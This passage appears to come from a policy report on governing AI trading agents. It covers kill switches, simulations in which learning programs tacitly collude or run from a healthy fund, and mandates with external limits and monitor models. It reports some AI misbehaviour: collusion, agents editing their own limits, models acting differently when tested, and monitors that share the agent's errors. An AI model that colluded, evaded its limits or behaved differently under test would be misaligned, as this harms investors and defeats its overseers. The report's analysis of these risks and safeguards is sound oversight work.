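The switch then has to work across venues. Currencies trade through banks and platforms in many countries, so a British order to stop trading sterling would leave much of the market open, and the selling could move there. For the switch to work, countries would need to agree before the crisis, at least on who calls whom and whose halt the others will follow.

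Any plan to stop trading must also account for open positions. A bank that has sold options may need to keep hedging, and a fund may have to sell assets to raise collateral it owes. One solution is to allow only orders that reduce a position. But a single exchange cannot always identify those orders, because a purchase there may hedge a sale elsewhere. The problem is worse when a widely used model is shut down, because every firm that relies on it could lose its hedging program at once.

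The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) for February record further objections from members of an expert group convened by the Bank and the FCA. AI agents may act too quickly for kill switches and the usual chain of escalation to keep up. A switch could also disable something essential, for instance by blocking payments across the financial system. Some members asked whether AI poses any danger that ordinary algorithmic trading does not. Others answered that AI is less predictable and operates at a larger scale.

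The objection about speed seems weaker, because an automatic halt can act as fast as an agent. The risk to payments is more serious, and is a reason to limit the switch to trading venues and leave payment and settlement systems alone.

Slow failures are even harder to stop. The Bank of England's minutes of the group's June meeting say that members distinguished a sudden outage from errors that spread gradually through many firms and become visible only when someone compares the firms. If twenty firms used similar models that all overvalued the same bonds by 3%, prices would look calm and no threshold would trigger, so a switch would be useless until the firms all tried to sell. Supervisors would need to collect information from the firms beforehand and compare how their models respond to the same hypothetical shock.

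A switch with a known threshold could also have its own magnet effect. Chen and colleagues theorize that investors who have borrowed sell before a halt because they cannot sell during it. The same reasoning applies to any firm whose agents might lose access to the market. If AI agents must stop after a 6% fall, their owners have a reason to sell after a 5% fall. Keeping the threshold secret would reduce this incentive, but market makers would then face a risk they could not measure and might quote less even on ordinary days.

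A cautious first step would be to improve existing trading halts by coordinating them across venues and rehearsing how trading restarts. Supervisors could then use simulations to look for failures that those halts would miss but an AI switch would catch.

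## What changes when the system learns or acts as an agent?

Researchers have simulated programs that learn by themselves how to trade or invest. In one simulation, trading programs that could not communicate earned more than they would have by competing. In another, thirty programs pulled their money out of a healthy fund. Nobody had told the programs to do either, and each order or withdrawal looked normal on its own, so a limit on order size or price would not have prevented either outcome.

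### Why learned behaviour is harder to bound

Suppose a written rule checks the price once a minute and sells 500 shares whenever it has fallen by 1% over the past minute. Anyone who reads the rule can see that it will sell at most 30,000 shares in an hour. A learned policy has no written rule to read, and testing it in every possible situation can be impractical. If it uses 20 inputs and each can take ten values, there are 10²⁰ possible situations. A computer that tested a million of them every second would need about three million years to finish.

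Firms test the program on a sample of market conditions, and most of that sample resembles the data used in training. If the spread never exceeded five cents in that data, nobody knows what the program will do when the spread is 40 cents. It might carry on as usual, stop trading or sell everything. Each retraining can also change how the program behaves, which is why ESMA wants firms to consider retesting afterwards.

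It is also often hard to find out why a learned program, such as a neural network, did something, even when the firm has recorded its inputs and actions. Agents built on large language models, the text-generating programs behind chatbots, can produce explanations in plain English, but these may be plausible and still have little to do with how the decision was made.

Several firms may also depend on the same model. In the British survey of October 2026, outside suppliers provided 39% of the AI systems firms reported and 53% of those they considered highly material, according to The Legal 500. For the highly material systems, 81% of firms relied on the supplier's assurances and contracts. These figures cover all of finance and do not show how many firms share a supplier, so they indicate dependence on outside suppliers but do not prove that trading desks use the same models.

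When trading firms share a model, their mistakes are less likely to cancel out. The review *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) points out that a market can produce sensible prices even if individual traders are naive, but only if their errors are independent. Suppose ten firms' models each have a 5% chance of wrongly selling on a given day. If the errors are independent, five or more firms will wrongly sell on the same day about once in 60 years. If all ten use the same model and data, they will all do so about once a month.

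### How trading programs can learn not to compete

The best-known experiment on this is in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* by Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025). They took a theoretical market in which a few speculators have information about an asset's value, and replaced the speculators with reinforcement-learning programs. Yang (2025), who discussed the paper at a workshop, describes the market as a generalised, infinitely repeated version of a standard 1985 model by the economist Albert Kyle. In Kyle's model, informed traders' orders arrive mixed with those of "noise traders", who buy and sell for unrelated reasons, and the price responds to the total.

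The programs used Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning. Each program kept a table with an estimate of how well each action paid in each situation. It usually picked the action with the highest estimate, sometimes tried another at random, and then adjusted the estimate for the action it took based on the result.

Dou and colleagues found that the programs sustained profits above the competitive level without any agreement, communication or intent. The programs traded less on their information than competing speculators would. An invented example shows why this is profitable. Two traders know that a share priced at €20.00 is worth €20.12. Every 1,000 shares they buy raise the price by one cent, and to keep the sums simple, they pay the final price for every share.

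| What the two traders do | Shares bought | Final price | Profit |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Both compete | 4,000 each | €20.080 | €160 each |
| Both hold back | 3,000 each | €20.060 | €180 each |
| One holds back, the other takes advantage | 3,000 and 4,500 | €20.075 | €135 and €202.50 |

The two traders earn more if both hold back. Everyone else is worse off, because the price moves only half of the way to the share's true value instead of two-thirds. But each trader can earn an extra €22.50 by buying more while the other holds back, so something has to stop them both from doing so.

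One of the two mechanisms that Dou and colleagues identify is a threat. Each program holds back as long as the price stays where it should, and trades aggressively for a while if the price moves too far. A trader who takes advantage of this restraint gains €22.50 once and then earns €160 a round instead of €180, so the losses from two rounds of punishment outweigh the gain. The programs cannot see each other's orders and have to infer them from the price. If noise traders often push the price around, a program can't tell a rival's large order from random buying, and the threat stops working. Accordingly, in their January 2025 draft, Dou and colleagues find this mechanism where the risk from noise trading is low and many investors pay little attention to information about the asset's value.

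The other mechanism, called over-pruning, needs no threat. A program places a large order, noise traders happen to move the price against it, and the program lowers its estimate of what large orders earn. After a few such results it stops placing them, even though they would be profitable on average. If its rivals learn in the same way, they all become too cautious, which raises their profits. This can happen even in efficient markets, where the threats do not work.

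The difference matters to anyone testing a program before release. A firm can look for threats by having a simulated rival trade aggressively for a few rounds and checking whether its own program retaliates. If over-pruning is the cause, the firm will see no retaliation. It could instead check whether its program would earn more by trading more against the same rivals. If so, and the program never trades more even when nobody would retaliate, it isn't really competing.

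Learning market makers may have the same problem. In *Market efficiency, informational asymmetry and pseudo-collusion of adaptively learning agents* (2024), Cont and Xiong trained competing market makers with deep reinforcement learning, and the market makers settled on wider spreads than competition would produce. If the spread in the pension fund's share were three cents instead of two, selling 500,000 shares at the bid would cost the fund an extra €2,500. No single market maker's quotes would look unusual, because the others would also have a three-cent spread.

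### Is it collusion, and would it happen in a real market?

Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects to the word "collusion" because it means a secret agreement and suggests wrongdoing, while the Wharton paper itself denies any agreement or intent. This point about language is fair, and it matters in law because competition rules usually target agreements more than high profits. A regulator that found two trading programs holding back would struggle to say who had done something wrong. But the objection doesn't change the economic result, because other investors get the same worse prices whether or not anyone agreed on them.

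A more serious concern is that the result may not carry over to real markets. The simulations describe the programs after their learning has settled, in a market whose basic rules stay the same. In real markets, traders enter and leave, and volatility changes before anything has time to settle. Suppose a third informed trader joins the example and also buys 3,000 shares. The price rises to €20.09, and each trader earns €90. Three competing traders would each buy 3,000 shares anyway, so holding back no longer gives them an advantage.

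It is also somewhat unclear who uses such programs. The ECB, the euro area's central bank, describes reinforcement learning as common in algorithmic trading, but none of the four large proprietary firms that the AFM surveyed in 2022 used it. Both could be true of different firms or years. The two best-known simulations use Q-learning, which is popular with researchers partly because it is simple, but a trading firm would probably choose something more advanced.

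A more advanced method might learn faster. Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, tested one in a simulated market where two firms sell products and set their own prices. The programs could reach a collusive outcome within 50,000 periods. In 36% of the simulations, they had also learned punishments that made a one-period price cut unprofitable. How long 50,000 periods would take depends on how often a program acts. The table assumes sessions of eight and a half hours and adds 500,000 periods, the length of training in the ECB's experiment below:

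| One decision every | 50,000 periods | 500,000 periods |
|---|---:|---:|
| Second | Under 2 sessions | 16 sessions |
| Minute | 98 sessions | About 4 years |
| Day | 200 years | 2,000 years |

A market maker that updates its quotes every second could therefore learn to collude within days, if the market stayed the same for that long. A fund that trades once a day could not learn this from live trading. Both could learn it beforehand in a simulator, but the live result would then depend on whether real rivals behave like the simulated ones. The customers in Frick's study also respond to prices in a completely predictable way, which makes a rival's price cut easy to detect. The evidence justifies testing for collusion before release, but it does not show that learned programs are colluding on exchanges today.

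### Thirty programs and a healthy fund

In a volatile market, it is more urgent to know whether learning programs will all sell at once. *Ex Machina*, a working paper by Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues that the ECB published in May 2026, tested this with a simulated investment fund. Fifty investors each own a share worth €1 (the currency is added here for illustration). Twenty always stay invested, and AI programs play the other thirty. Each program can stay invested or redeem its share, which means cashing it in immediately for €1.

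The return from staying depends on the fund's health, θ, a number between 0 and 1. If nobody redeems, investors who stay receive an average of 2θ. But the fund has to sell €1.25 of its assets to pay out €1, because its investments are hard to sell quickly, and the investors who stay bear that loss. With W redemptions, an investor who stays receives

2θ × (50 − 1.25W) / (50 − W)

Applying the formula to three funds gives these average payments:

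| Health of the fund | Nobody else redeems | 15 others redeem | 29 others redeem |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Weak, θ = 0.4 | €0.80 | €0.71 | €0.52 |
| Middling, θ = 0.6 | €1.20 | €1.07 | €0.79 |
| Strong, θ = 0.8 | €1.60 | €1.43 | €1.05 |

Since redeeming pays €1, investors should always leave the weak fund and stay in the strong one. Runs can start in the middling fund, because staying is best if the others stay and redeeming is best if they leave. In theory, a fund is in this middle range when θ is between 0.5 and about 0.77.

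The researchers first trained Q-learning programs on a fund that always paid the average. The programs coordinated perfectly, all redeeming when θ was below about 0.56 and all staying invested when it was higher. This is reassuring because they stayed in most of the funds where a run was possible.

The next experiment added the risk of default. If nobody redeemed, a fund with θ = 0.8 now had an 80% chance of paying €2 to each investor and a 20% chance of paying nothing. The average was still €1.60, so a program that maximises its average return should behave exactly as before. Instead, the programs redeemed from nearly all the funds, including strong ones. The point at which they switched from all leaving to all staying moved to roughly θ = 0.85. In the strong fund with θ = 0.8, the thirty programs each took €1 when they could have averaged €1.60 by all staying.

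The cause is a learning fault called the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that sits on a hot stove lid will never sit on one again, even a cold one. After every result, the programs kept 90% of their old estimate and added 10% of the new payment. A default pays nothing, so it cuts the estimate by a tenth. Five defaults in a row lower an estimate of €1.60 to €0.94, which is less than the €1 from redeeming, so the program starts to redeem.

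The chance of five defaults in a row is only one in 3,125, but training ran for 500,000 rounds, so such streaks were almost certain to occur. Once a program redeems, it observes what staying pays only when it experiments, which it did in fewer than 1% of rounds by the end of training. It therefore rarely corrects its low estimate of the payoff from staying. Each program that redeems also reduces the payment to those that stay, so they learn to redeem too.

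Over-pruning works much like the hot stove effect, in that programs that learn in similar ways make the same mistake together. However, over-pruning raised the speculators' profits, while the hot stove effect lowers the investors' returns.

Anand and colleagues found that slower learning only delayed the run. Paying investors €0.75 after a default, while keeping the average return the same, lowered the switching point by about 20 percentage points, and the programs no longer left funds in which staying was clearly better. When the fund could also run out of cash, making redemption risky as well, the programs became even more inclined to leave, and the switching point moved to about θ = 0.95.

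Giving each program a slightly different estimate of the fund's health prevented the full runs. Some programs redeemed and others stayed, though more redeemed than theory predicts. This is some evidence that a market is safer when traders see different information, and it supports the worry about many firms buying the same data and models.

### The same experiment with language models

Anand and colleagues then replaced the Q-learning programs with a language model, the May 2025 version of DeepSeek's R1. They described the fund in a prompt and asked for one decision, redeem or stay. They simulated each of the thirty investors with a separate request to the same model. The model did not learn from repeated rounds.

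| Situation | Q-learning programs | Language-model investors |
|---|---|---|
| Middling fund, no default risk | All switch together at θ ≈ 0.56 | Split between redeeming and staying |
| Strong fund, default risk added | Mostly redeem | Stay |
| Each sees a different noisy estimate | Redeem too often | Close to the theory |

The language model, R1, handled default risk better because it calculated the average return from the prompt and had no bad experiences to overreact to. But its decisions were harder to predict in the middling funds. A second language model sorted the reasoning that R1 had written before each decision. In some cases, R1 assumed that everyone would choose the best joint outcome and concluded that it should stay. In others, it planned for the worst case or assumed that the other investors were equally likely to redeem or stay, and concluded that it should redeem.

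All thirty requests contained the same prompt, and the researchers had set the model's randomness to zero. Tiny numerical differences between the runs still produced different arguments and decisions. A firm investigating a bad trade may get a different answer when it reruns the prompt, so it has to save the original reasoning and inputs when the model makes the decision.

The wording of the prompt also changed the results. When the researchers removed all mention of a fund and presented the choice as an abstract game, fewer investors redeemed. They suspect that financial language makes the model more cautious because of how developers train it to satisfy human raters, but they did not test this. Because editing a prompt can change how an agent trades, a trading firm should treat each edit as a change to the algorithm and test it, even if the model and code stay the same.

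The experiment shows that the type of AI can change what a group of investors does, but it cannot predict what today's agents would do on an exchange. It covered one decision, included only one language model, which newer ones have since overtaken, and repeated each setting only three times. The investors had no order book or news, and the fund had no trading halt or other safeguard that could have stopped a run.

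Anand and colleagues cite three other experiments with language models. Lopez-Lira (2025) built an open simulated market where language-model traders face value investors, momentum traders, market makers and contrarians. Gao and colleagues (2024) found that varied language-model investors produced price movements similar to those in real markets. Fish and colleagues (2024) found that language-model agents setting product prices learned to collude. So collusion is not confined to Q-learning, although setting a product's price is easier than trading in a noisy market.

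Central banks have started their own tests. In a letter that lawmakers published in April 2026, the Bank of England said it was working with other countries' authorities on how AI agents might affect trading, with a focus on herding (Insurance Journal, *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System*, 2026). In June, Breeden described experiments with the German central bank and the Bank for International Settlements to find out which features of an agent's design cause herding. One of these, Project Logos, puts language-model agents in a simulated financial market. It could answer the question the ECB's experiment leaves open, particularly if the simulated market includes halts and position limits.

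### From approving trades to granting authority

An agent can research a share, decide to sell it, choose an execution algorithm and watch the result, all within a few minutes. Approving each step would be as impractical as approving every child order. The alternative is to approve a mandate in advance, which sets out what the agent may do, with how much money and for how long. Suppose the pension fund lets an agent manage a small part of its portfolio:

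| Part of the mandate | Example |
|---|---|
| Capital | €1 million, no borrowing |
| Instruments | Fifty large European shares, no options or futures |
| Turnover | At most €3 million a day |
| Loss | No new positions after losing €20,000 in a day |
| Exceptions | A person decides on anything outside these limits |
| Expiry | The authority ends on Friday unless someone renews it |

The cap on capital limits the worst loss to €1 million, since the agent cannot borrow or sell short, but it does not limit how often the agent trades. If a share costs €20 and has a spread of two cents, buying and then selling €1 million of shares costs about €1,000. An agent that did this 100 times in a day would lose nearly €100,000 even if the price did not change, so the mandate also needs limits on turnover and daily loss.

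Someone also has to add up the limits across agents. Ten agents with limits of €1 million each may all buy the same share, particularly if they run on the same model, leaving the fund with a €10 million position that nobody approved.

These limits have to be outside the model. A language model may misread an instruction in its prompt not to spend more than €1 million, or lose track of it during a long task. A separate program that rejects any order above the limit works however the agent arrived at the order. The agent must not be able to edit that program or its settings. This is easy to get wrong with agents that write and run code, because someone may have given them wide access to the firm's systems for another purpose.

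External limits have the most evidence behind them of the measures here. Regulated firms already use them routinely on ordinary algorithms, and the experiments with learned market making and execution tested them in simulation. They also have known weaknesses. A hard inventory cap did not stop the learned market maker from losing money at the cap, and there is no reason to expect an agent to do better.

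*Could financial infrastructure be used to govern AI agents?* (2025), a post on Bank Underground, a blog for Bank of England staff, suggests putting some of the limits in the financial system itself. Regulators could require registration of the digital wallets that agents control, cap spending from those wallets or restrict their purpose, flag unusual activity, and prepare powers to cut agents off in high-risk situations. The post calls this "reversible unhobbling", which means giving AI systems access to tools while keeping the ability to control and withdraw that access. An outside cap works even if the agent's owner has been careless. But the proposals concern payments and financial infrastructure in general, and the post does not test them in trading.

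To keep the agent's authority bounded, the firm should also log the model version, the prompt, the data the agent received, its written reasons and the result of the external limit checks for each order. The ECB's experiment shows that researchers can sort such reasons and connect them to decisions, which could help a supervisor notice that many agents have begun to expect a fall. Logs should also help someone find suspicious trades. But the experiment doesn't prove that the written reasons caused the decisions, so the firm needs to compare them with what the agent did and the data it had.

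Under staged autonomy, an agent starts by recommending trades, then trades a small amount, and receives more money and freedom as it proves reliable. This would extend firms' practice of making pilot trades, which can also miss faults that appear only in volatile markets. Breeden also mentions evidence that some AI models behave differently in tests than in real use. A stage with a little real money may therefore be more informative than a longer stage in a simulator.

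The firm could also reduce an agent's authority automatically, for example by allowing only trades that reduce its positions when volatility rises above any level the agent was tested at. As with market makers' quotes, cutting the permitted order size in steps would harm the market less than if hundreds of agents stopped buying at once.

Some firms may want a second model to monitor the first, since a person can't read thousands of logs a day. Suppose an agent sends 10,000 orders a day, ten of them bad. A monitoring model that catches 90% of the bad orders and wrongly flags 1% of the good ones produces about 109 alerts, of which only nine are genuine. One person can check 109 alerts a day, but may get used to dismissing them.

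The calculation assumes that the two models make different mistakes. If both come from the same supplier and share the error behind five of the ten bad orders, the monitor can catch at most the other five. A firm should monitor the agent with a different kind of model, or with a simple program that checks specific facts, such as whether a news story the agent cites exists. There is much less evidence for model monitors in trading than for external limits, so for now a firm should use model monitors to direct a person's attention, not to replace any hard limit.

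### What officials said in 2026

Regulators mostly agree that people cannot approve everything an agent does. They disagree about whether existing rules are enough for what replaces approval.

Breeden went further than other senior British officials in the June speech that raised the idea of a market-wide switch, saying that relying on a human in the loop for every agent action was unlikely to be realistic. Existing frameworks were not designed for autonomous agents, and governance and accountability may need more sophisticated ones. Breeden also argued that financial stability is now a question of whether the system can observe and contain what the models do together, as well as whether each firm can use them well.

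Breeden proposed no specific rule in the speech and said that trading firms so far use autonomous AI mostly for lower-risk tasks such as research. CNA's *Bank of England's Breeden signals new rules to govern agentic AI* went further than the speech when it described it as a sign that the Bank saw a need for special AI regulation.

In a speech published on 11 November, Jonathan Hall, an outgoing external member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, described a "new age of delegation". According to The Legal 500, he argued that delegation is old, as is the risk that the person or system doing the job pursues something other than what its principal wants. Hall stressed governance, transparency, accountability and compliance with current rules. He did not call for new regulations, but he did warn that trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of liquidity,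 as Jakubowski (2026) reports in *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*.

Supervising an agent is like supervising a human trader, up to a point. Banks have never approved each trade that an experienced trader makes. They limit the trader's positions and losses, have someone independent watch, and withdraw the trader's authority if the rules are broken, much like a mandate for an agent. Agents are easier to supervise in one respect, because a firm can test the same agent in a thousand simulated crashes. But a bank cannot threaten an agent with dismissal or prosecution, and ten copies of an agent may all make the same decision where ten traders might differ.

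The FCA is also not asking for new powers yet. Its chief executive, Nikhil Rathi, told Parliament's Treasury Committee on 13 October that the priority was to make full use of its existing powers, according to The Legal 500. He may still want to change how the regulator works. In *Rethinking regulation for the age of AI* (2026), a speech drafted for an event in June, Rathi argued that AI is developing faster than traditional regulation and called for more awareness of system-wide risks.

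On 19 October, Jessica Rusu, who is responsible for data and information at the FCA, said the regulator would work with firms and AI laboratories on a framework for agents that covers their identity, the authority delegated to them, accountability and execution. The FCA also confirmed that its rules on reporting major incidents will extend to significant AI failures and near misses. Reports of near misses could be especially useful in trading. If an agent tries to sell a hundred times too many shares and a hard limit blocks the order, nobody loses money, but other firms using the same model would want to know about the error.

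In June, the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators from major economies, called for tighter safeguards against the risks of AI agents. CNA reports that the board considered agents a distinct challenge to human oversight. According to a note in Breeden's speech, the board opened a consultation on 10 June about sound practices for adopting AI responsibly. The consultation asked for comments on proposals, so it did not create duties for trading firms.

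By late November, the Bank of England had become more concerned. Its *Financial Stability Report* (2026) says that recent incidents have shown how hard it is to align and control individual agents and groups of interacting agents. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports that the Financial Policy Committee also examined what could happen to markets when many agents respond to similar information.

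Hall and the FCA seem right about the individual firm, because RTS 6 applies to an agent that sends orders just as it does to any other algorithm. The case for new rules is stronger for problems that arise between firms, such as collusion and herding. Anand and colleagues recommend that regulators collect data on which types of AI market participants use and how they train them. Only a supervisor can ask every firm for this information, and a firm can show that its own agent stayed within every limit and still not know that nineteen competitors are running the same model.
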